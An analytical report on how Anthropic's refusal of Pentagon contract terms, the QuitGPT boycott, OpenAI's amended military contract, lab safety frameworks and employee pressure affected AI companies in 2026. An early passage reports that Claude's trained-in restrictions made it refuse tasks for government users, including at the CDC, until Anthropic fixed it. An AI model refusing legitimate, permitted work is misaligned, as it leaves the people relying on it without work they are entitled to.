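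The majority also thought Claude's behaviour gave the Pentagon a practical reason to worry. Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model, and these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin had found that Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude once the military had it. Both findings can be right, because training can make a model refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. Lin described one such refusal in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix it.

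Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any supplier prepared to enforce a contract restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. This is the more worrying consequence for other AI companies, since almost every software licence restricts use.

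The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the reason affects whether public support can protect a restriction. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. If she is right, a company that refuses quietly might lose only the contract, but its customers won't know to reward it for refusing. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. On that view, keeping quiet wouldn't have helped. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

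### Would Anthropic have held without public support?

Amodei refused before the surge of sign-ups, so the surge can't have caused the decision. He may still have expected a reward for refusing, or feared losing customers if he gave in.

Fear of losing customers is an unconvincing explanation for Anthropic's refusal on its own, given the likely costs. If the "multiple billions" that Anthropic forecast it would lose meant $3 billion, refusing was cheaper only if giving in would have driven away customers worth more than about a fifth of its annualised revenue in February. Most of Anthropic's customers were businesses that used Claude for ordinary work. The calculation may overstate the loss Anthropic expected, because Amodei didn't know on 26 February how far Hegseth would go. But Hegseth had already threatened to cut the company off from everyone connected with the Pentagon.

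Employees may have mattered more. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and some could have left if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Retreat would also have been embarrassing. In January, Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI in surveillance and weapons, and its readers would have noticed if the company abandoned those limits a month later. Anthropic had agreed in private to give up most of its other restrictions, and few outsiders would have known. Its leaders may have kept the two on surveillance and weapons because they feared public embarrassment, or because they cared more about them.

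Anthropic says it refused out of conviction. It told the court that removing the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Any company in such a dispute has reason to describe its motives that way, and Anthropic weakened a different safety promise in the same month. The technology newsletter Stratechery takes the more sceptical view that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government.

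Investors were poorly placed to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. After the share sale, the seven founders will control just over half of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A company under ordinary shareholder control might have faced more pressure to agree.

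On this evidence, Anthropic would probably have refused on 26 February even if it had expected no reward from the public. Public support may have made it easier to keep refusing over the following weeks, while worried customers were calling and the company was still exchanging drafts with Michael. Nobody outside the company can say how much that support mattered. Minutes of the board's discussions that February would be better evidence than sales figures.

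### The suppliers that replaced Claude

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for classified military work. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Google signed a contract two months after Anthropic's refusal. That refusal may have led OpenAI to ask for more protection than it otherwise would have, but the Pentagon still got advanced AI from companies that accepted its main term.

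Smaller firms benefited too. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling defence start-ups such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI. EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, which was signed within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Its chief executive said he suspected the dispute had sped this up but couldn't prove it.

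By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that the break had made officials realise how heavily they depended on one supplier. If the Pentagon now spreads its work among several companies, the next one to refuse a contract term will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

A company with an unusually capable model may keep some of that power. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

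## The ChatGPT boycott and the growth of Claude in 2026

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work on 27 February 2026, hours after the Trump administration cut off Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic earlier that day. Many ChatGPT users were angry, and switching to Claude was unusually easy because the two products do much the same things and both have free versions. Their makers had also just taken opposite sides in the dispute, so it was a good test of whether customers can discipline an AI company over a restriction.

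### The first weekend

The best-known figure is the analytics firm Sensor Tower's estimate that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295 percent higher on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, or nearly four times as high. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the firm's other estimates for those days.

| Change from the day before, US | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
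|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not reported | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not reported |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Day-on-day percentages don't show how many people uninstalled ChatGPT, and Sensor Tower didn't publish the number. Its figures do allow an estimate of one-star reviews, which rose 775 percent on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and rose another 480 percent on Monday, to just over 5,000. That implies about 50 one-star reviews on Friday and 430 on Saturday. The 775 percent rise, which the press repeated widely, was therefore about 380 extra reviews of an app with hundreds of millions of users.

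The choice of starting day also matters. ChatGPT's downloads had jumped on Friday, so after two days of decline they were only about 6 percent lower than on Thursday. Saturday's 13 percent fall in daily users is measured against a working day, when many people use ChatGPT for their jobs. Compared with the previous week, ChatGPT had lost 2 percent of its American daily users.

From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. But deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription or stop anyone from using the website, and some people will have reinstalled it. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from Apptopia, another analytics firm, reports that ChatGPT had 8 percent more downloads in March than in February. March is three days longer, so downloads per day fell by about 2 percent.

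Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. Store rankings depend on recent downloads, so a small app can outrank one that most interested people already have. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Claude had already been climbing for a month, from 124th on 28 January. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February and had stayed in the top ten since.

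Some people seem to have turned to Claude because of Anthropic's public refusal, before they had any reason to leave OpenAI. Claude's downloads rose 37 percent on Friday, the day after the refusal, when few people could yet have heard about OpenAI's deal. Revenue from subscriptions bought in Claude's app rose by about 60 percent over Friday and Saturday, so some of the new users paid.

### QuitGPT's own count

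QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, began before the Pentagon contract. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) describes it gaining support in early February as a political and ethical protest. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people gave as one reason for leaving a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund. Some of them would probably have left regardless of the contract's terms.

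QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants on 2 March, according to Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* (2026), and more than 2.5 million within about a week, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Both totals come from the campaign and combine people who cancelled a subscription with people who pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared a message about the boycott. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* relays a claim that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid plans. That is possible, but days earlier the campaign had given 1.5 million as its total for every kind of participation.

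Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users. The newsletter writer Alberto (2026) called the boycott a rounding error in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* He imagined a larger loss of 10 million users, 500,000 of them paying. That would cost OpenAI about $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4 percent of the $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

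The boycott looks larger, though, when compared with the contract. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. If the company lost $10 million of revenue a month at first, and the loss had a half-life of about 14 months, it would eventually lose as much as the contract could bring in. If 1.5 million people cancelled plans at $20 a month, the loss would reach that total with a half-life of less than five months. These figures compare revenue, not profit, and the campaign's highest claim may well be wrong. They still show that OpenAI could have lost money on the deal without a noticeable effect on its accounts. Altman also had a stronger reason to sign than the contract's value, because he had just seen what the government did to a company that refused.

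### Shares of daily users after March

Apptopia takes a group of apps and estimates each one's *share of daily active users*, meaning its share of all the people who open any app in the group on a given day. The table shows Apptopia's estimates for the United States.

| Month | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3% | not reported |
| January 2026 | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | nearly 4% | 42% |
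| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |
| May | about 17% | not reported |
| July | 16.6% | not reported |
| August | 14.4% | not reported |

Claude's growth continued long after the news coverage had died down, but its last two shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Until the spring, Apptopia counted seven apps: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek. In July it added Meta AI, which reduced every other app's share. In September it also left out Copilot, which Microsoft was merging into another app. Meta AI had about 18 percent of the new group in both July and August. Without Meta AI, Claude's share would have been roughly 20 percent in July and 17.5 percent in August, so its August share was still about the same as in May.

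Even so, Claude's daily users fell 7 percent in August, to 12.4 percent below their June peak. Its downloads, at 3.2 million, were 57 percent below March. Part of the decline reflected a general slowdown, since combined downloads of the eight leading apps fell 28 percent over the same period.

Downloads of Claude fell off much faster than use did. Claude had 7.4 million downloads in March, nearly three times as many as in February. If February's level was normal, the excess fell from about 4.9 million in March to about 0.7 million in August, a half-life of a little under two months. This estimate is rough because Claude was already growing in February and downloads would probably not have stayed at that level. Daily use kept rising until June, so people who had downloaded Claude in the spring evidently kept opening it, unlike the first-time buyers in the Goya buycott, who didn't come back.

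Monthly visits to Claude's website levelled off too. They rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 million and 969 million from May to August, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Six months after their first visit, 45 percent of new users were still coming back, up from 25 percent in earlier data. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Claude had 14.8 percent of American visits to chatbot websites in October, close to Gemini's 16.5 percent.

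OpenAI says ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in late February to 1.2 billion in November. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a record 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, more than four-fifths of the total for six chatbots. The session count covers every visit worldwide on phones and computers, so it can't be compared with Apptopia's count of Americans who open an app. The boycott did not stop ChatGPT's worldwide growth in users or sessions.

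### How much the dispute contributed

ChatGPT's share had been falling for at least a year before the Pentagon deal. Apptopia put it at 69.1 percent in January 2025, and it fell about 24 points over the next twelve months as Gemini and Grok grew. It then fell about 3.3 points in February, almost entirely before the deal, another 3.3 points in March, and only 0.6 in April. A boycott that drove away many users should have made the fall steeper, but the monthly figures show no sign of that.

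The dispute's effect on Claude is harder to estimate. Claude's daily users rose 167 percent in March, but its share had grown almost as fast in February. Early in the year Anthropic had improved the product and advertised it, including in Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. In its March brief, Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to product advances and campaigns to promote installs, and much less to public sympathy over the dispute.

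Apptopia reached that conclusion within days of the surge, before it had figures for March. Growth that fast rarely lasts two months in a row, so without the dispute Claude would probably have grown more slowly in March than in February. Advertisements broadcast nearly three weeks earlier also do not easily explain the jump in downloads the day after the refusal. The dispute plausibly introduced Claude to many Americans when the product was good enough to keep them. If so, the benefit to Anthropic could last even if almost none of those people still think about the Pentagon. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the dispute introduced to Claude.

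At the end of April, Google signed a military contract that one lawyer considered more permissive than OpenAI's. Some of its employees protested, but customers organised nothing on the scale of QuitGPT. Google reported 950 million monthly users of its Gemini app in July and more than a billion in August. Some people who left ChatGPT in March probably chose Gemini, whose American downloads rose on the weekend of the boycott. Within two months, Google had licensed that product for "any lawful purpose" too. Customers seem to have reacted more to the drama of one company replacing another overnight than to the terms on which the military could use the product.

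### Did Claude's users leave ChatGPT?

Two analytics firms give different accounts of whether Claude was taking users from ChatGPT. Apptopia wrote in June that it was not doing so on mobile. From January to May, the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 to 65.8 percent, and the share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent. On these figures, most people who tried Claude kept using ChatGPT as well.

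Sensor Tower gave more weight to switching. Its June report, as summarised by The American Bazaar (2026), described users as increasingly willing to change assistants, often because of a specific event, such as the surge in uninstalls after OpenAI's contract. The firm estimated that ChatGPT's worldwide share had fallen from 50 percent in January to 46 percent in May, while Claude's had reached 10.3 percent.

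The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. Some people deleted ChatGPT in protest, and a much larger number downloaded Claude without deleting anything. In Apptopia's figures for March, the total number of daily users of the seven apps grew about 5 percent. For every 100 of these users in February, ChatGPT went from 42 to about 41, while Claude went from about 4 to more than 10. By this rough measure, even if everyone who left ChatGPT had moved to Claude, they would account for only about a fifth of Claude's gain.

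Together, Apptopia's overlap percentages imply that Claude had about one-eighteenth as many users as ChatGPT in May, but the firm's figures for share of daily users imply that Claude had nearly half as many. Apptopia must have counted users differently in the two calculations, so the rise in overlap is more trustworthy than its exact level.

People who kept both apps used ChatGPT somewhat less. Apptopia found that ChatGPT users spent 13.5 percent less time in the app in the 30 days after downloading Claude than in the 30 days before. In the three other chatbot pairings it studied, people spent more time in their old app after downloading a new one. OpenAI therefore lost some user time to Claude that a count of daily users would miss. But trying a second free app takes a protester almost no effort, as it did when WhatsApp users downloaded Signal, and a company can survive many users doing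 so.

### What OpenAI changed

The protest got its clearest result within three days, when OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to change their contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, quoted some of the original terms, which let the military use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the formula Anthropic had rejected. One clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could still allow monitoring with some constraints. The clause also didn't mention data the government buys from commercial brokers, such as records of people's locations or web browsing.

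Altman then approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. By Monday 2 March they had agreed on two more sentences about surveillance, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that nobody had formally signed them yet. The first bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department states that it understands this ban to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had promised not to let intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) use its services without a new agreement.

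The sentence on commercial data is a real concession on paper, because it forbids something that "all lawful purposes" would allow. The rest is weaker. The ban opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it goes no further than those laws. It also covers only intentional surveillance. An agency that targets a foreigner and records the Americans who phone him could say that it never intended to monitor the Americans.

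In a magazine article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that much of what ordinary people would call automated mass surveillance is not illegal. AI could, for example, make sense of government files that were too large and disorganised for officials to search. According to the article, an exception in one part of a contract can also cancel a restriction in another, and OpenAI had released only fragments of its contract. The Intercept (2026) asked the company for the full wording and received links to Altman's earlier statements.

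The promise about intelligence agencies was also narrower than it may have sounded. Poulson found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it published the promise. Cyber Command is a military command for operations in computer networks, and OpenAI board member Paul Nakasone used to run it and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command isn't formally an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the promise, but a reader who thought the promise meant OpenAI avoided this kind of work would have been mistaken.

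The amendment did not change the weapons clause, which bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes wouldn't loosen the limit because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published clause gives a date for the Pentagon directive on testing such weapons, but not for the policies that require human control.

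OpenAI's main answer to its critics was that it would run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety software and cleared OpenAI staff involved. It said this would let it check independently whether the military broke the restrictions. If this works as described, it is a significant advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, under which Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which the contract rules out. But a model in a data centre could still help choose targets, as Maven's software does.

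It isn't clear whose objections moved Altman. Customers, experts and OpenAI's employees all complained at once, and he explained himself to employees before he shared the same message publicly. He acted before anyone could have known how many subscribers would leave for good, so he was probably responding to fear of a larger loss. The Pentagon also had good reasons to agree. It had just expelled a major supplier of AI for classified work, and it gave up little by promising not to do something it said it had never wanted to do. An official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

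### The joint letter and the resignation

Employees at Google and OpenAI had begun to organise before OpenAI signed. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

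The letter was unusual because staff at competing firms were trying to stop the Pentagon from playing their employers off against each other. The plan needed every company to refuse, and it failed when OpenAI announced its deal on the day the letter became news. Google held out for two more months. Of the 450 signatures that Engadget counted, almost 400 came from Google and only a few dozen from OpenAI.

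On 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and filed a court brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing one leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI had told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk label, so its employees weren't contradicting it on that point.

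Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the contract within a week of the amendment. She said that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Early reports called her the head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later clarified that other people led the robotics and consumer hardware divisions. Nolan wrote on 10 March that OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the controversy. That is a small number compared with the dozen who left Google over Maven, and the amendment may have persuaded others to stay.

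### What the contract records add

In September 2026 The Intercept published details from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract records, which it had obtained through a lawsuit. The records are the best available way to check what OpenAI had told the public, although the government had blacked out much of the text.

The most awkward document for OpenAI is a version of its contract labelled P00003, which calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". In February OpenAI had said that it was not giving the military models with their "guardrails off". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI said that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

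A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days after that said the document was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the documents marks any of them as a draft. A separate page shows that both sides signed a version numbered P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the public announcement. OpenAI's explanation could still be true if the parties changed the text and kept the number. The Pentagon's lawyer promised to release the signed text, which could settle the matter, but gave no date.

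The 27 February contract, which covers classified networks, has a section under the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government has redacted all of it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed the demand for fewer refusals or agreed to a milder version. A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no safeguards, since ordinary chatbots also refuse many legitimate military questions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thought the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards.

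The records partly confirm OpenAI's description of its oversight. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the February contract places OpenAI engineers inside the military, as the company had said. But it describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system, including in commands that run combat operations, whereas OpenAI had presented their presence as a safeguard. The same engineers could do both jobs, though being sent to make the product useful to commanders leaves them poorly placed to police how commanders use it.

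The contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which may contain the controls OpenAI described, but the government has redacted that too. The records for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they cover earlier prototype work, so the difference doesn't yet show that OpenAI negotiated better terms. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the Pentagon to hand over Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks.

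## Safety promises and staff pressure inside AI laboratories

Outsiders can tell from the blacked-out pages of OpenAI's contract that the contract exists and roughly what it covers. They have less evidence when an AI laboratory promises to test its models, or to stop work on one that turns out to be dangerous. Laboratories publish these promises in *safety frameworks*, which set rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for what the company will do when it finds them. If a laboratory skips a test, customers probably won't be able to tell from the product. Employees might know about it, so any discipline is more likely to start with them.

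### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that crosses a danger threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. The April 2025 version added an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements".

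OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment, but they have to trust its judgment on the other three.

There is a reasonable case for the exception, since strict safeguards on ChatGPT prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But it also lets the least careful company in the industry weaken OpenAI's promise. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and of another change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

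No published figures show that customers, recruits or investors reacted to OpenAI's change. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 to 800 million by October, while investors raised their valuation of OpenAI from $300 billion to $500 billion. A few people may have left over the change, but probably not many. OpenAI had only said what it might do one day, so customers had even less to object to than when Google removed its weapons pledge two months earlier.

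### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stricter promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

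Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a roadmap for safety work, risk reports, outside reviews and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the update as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Semafor quoted an executive's remark to Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance.

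A promise to pause matters only if the company would rather continue, so a policy that lets managers decide at the time gives up most of the promise's value. Such a promise is like Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. This is a loss of reputation, although it isn't clear that any of these people were customers.

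Anthropic's sales can't show whether customers minded the change to its pause commitment. Two days after the change, the company refused the Pentagon's terms, and soon more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude. That growth would have hidden the loss of any customers who left over the commitment. Investors more than doubled their valuation of the company within about three months. They may even have liked the change, since a promise to stop work is a risk to shareholders. There seem to be no public figures on whether recruits turned Anthropic down because of the change.

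Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, bringing the total to eight versions since 2023. It publishes marked-up copies of the recent revisions, so readers can see what changed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and to explain any important change within 30 days. The law makes it harder to drop a promise quietly, but readers still can't tell from the published text whether a company keeps its promises.

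### Two decisions in three days

Anthropic weakened one safety commitment on 24 February and accepted heavy penalties to keep two others on 26 February. The timing is probably a coincidence, because rewriting a long policy takes months and the Pentagon set its deadline only on the day the new version appeared.

Keeping the promise to pause could have lost Anthropic far more business than keeping its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The restrictions put its government business at risk, and perhaps its sales to military contractors, but a long pause might have let competitors take customers of every kind. The public was also much more likely to notice if Anthropic gave in to the Pentagon. The Pentagon is famous, the deadline was public, and most people can understand why a company wouldn't help to spy on Americans. People have to read a technical policy to learn what a laboratory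 will do if a future model reaches a certain level. Both differences are consistent with Anthropic keeping the promises that put less business at risk and would have been more embarrassing to break.

Anthropic can also argue that if it pauses while less careful companies continue, they will build the dangerous model anyway and Anthropic will have less influence over it. But the same argument would have justified signing with the Pentagon, since OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours. Anthropic could answer that a pause is worthwhile only if it prevents a catastrophe, while a company can have good reason to refuse to take part in mass surveillance even if another company will. This position is coherent, and many people hold a similar one about selling weapons. It also implies that the public should expect Anthropic to keep its promises to refuse certain work more reliably than its promises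 to pause.

### Scoring the White House promises

The best attempt to check many promises at once is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which found large differences between companies. It turned eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately, agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues.

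OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. The average was 53 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13. Apple had joined in July 2024, about a year after the first companies, so it had less time to publish anything. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and eleven scored zero. The average for that commitment was 22.9 percent in the study's detailed results but 17 percent in its summary.

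A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, since the company might protect its weights well and sensibly keep quiet about how. A high score can also mean little, because companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise, and the researchers recommend that companies disclose this in future.

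All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. This is plausible, since listing a model's capabilities also advertises it. Customers apparently reward that kind of openness, but a company gains much less by publishing evidence that its model might be dangerous.

No known study has tested whether the scores affected sales, hiring or investment. Apple's last place did it no obvious harm, and the company reported record revenue for the final quarter of 2025, a few months after the study appeared. Few iPhone buyers had probably heard of the score. AI engineers are more likely to have read the study, so a researcher could check whether they became less willing to join the companies near the bottom.

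### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees once came close to leaving en masse. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI's business. The board's legal duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and its independent directors held no shares so that they could overrule commercial interests.

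Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had changed his mind and signed the letter.

Money gave employees a strong reason to sign. Investors were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year, and the sale was likely to collapse if Altman did not return. Employees also risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs and said it would match their pay.

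Many employees were also loyal to Altman, who had led the company through its sudden success, and the board had explained almost nothing. Some probably felt social pressure too, since anyone who didn't sign was soon in a small minority. Loyalty and money both gave nearly everyone a reason to sign, so we can't tell from the signatures which mattered more. An offer that separated the two motives, such as a guarantee that the share sale would go ahead without Altman, would have been a better test.

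The staff revolt over Altman's dismissal wasn't simply opposition to safety. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, however, said afterwards that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the reason, the board had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't use it in practice if the staff would leave with him. Any later board that wants to stop a profitable project on safety grounds has to consider that employees with valuable shares might side with management again.

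OpenAI's employees had far more power than the Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018, because almost everyone at OpenAI wanted the same thing and a single employer was ready to hire them all. Someone who leaves a laboratory because they think AI is advancing too quickly has no such offer, since the other leading laboratories are in the same race.

### The price of criticising OpenAI

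OpenAI's employees had less freedom to speak than outsiders realised. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

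Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to take back former employees' shares, and that OpenAI had never done so. Vox then published company documents containing the threat, some with his signature. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and within a week of the first report OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the agreement bound both sides.

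Publicity clearly worked here. OpenAI gave up little by backing down, as did Google when it retreated from a similar clause in 2026. Every current employee also had a selfish reason to object, because all of them would leave one day. OpenAI had to compete for new researchers too, and a recruit who read about the agreements would have wondered what else was in the contract.

The agreements make OpenAI's earlier record hard for outsiders to interpret. Before May 2024, a former employee who said nothing might have been satisfied, or might just have wanted to keep their shares. The agreements also helped managers, since a company that expects departing employees to stay quiet has less to fear from breaking a promise only they know about.

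At about the same time, OpenAI lost both leaders of a team it had set up to control AI systems smarter than people. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but several people told Fortune that the team never received that much. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the company's products.

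### What a good cause is worth in wages

A worse reputation could force a laboratory to pay more for new staff even if nobody resigned. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano offered short jobs on two online marketplaces and told a randomly chosen group of workers about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers asked for less money than the others for the same job. In one of the two experiments, the best performers were willing to give up the most pay.

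Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They advertised data-entry work to more than a thousand job seekers, varying the wage and whether the advertisement described the work as socially useful. The social message attracted 25 percent more applicants, about as many as a 36 percent pay rise would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and made fewer mistakes.

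If anything like this holds in AI, a reputation for safety is worth a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory has 5,000 employees who cost it an average of $1 million a year each. If losing its reputation meant paying them 5 percent more, it would spend an extra $250 million a year, more than the maximum value of the two-year Pentagon agreements. Managers might therefore worry about recruitment long before anyone resigns.

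The experiments still differ greatly from work at an AI laboratory. They were short, paid modest wages and tested whether people like a good cause when they hear about one, but not what happens when an employer abandons its cause after people have joined and received shares. A researcher with several million dollars in unsold shares might strongly dislike the change and still stay.

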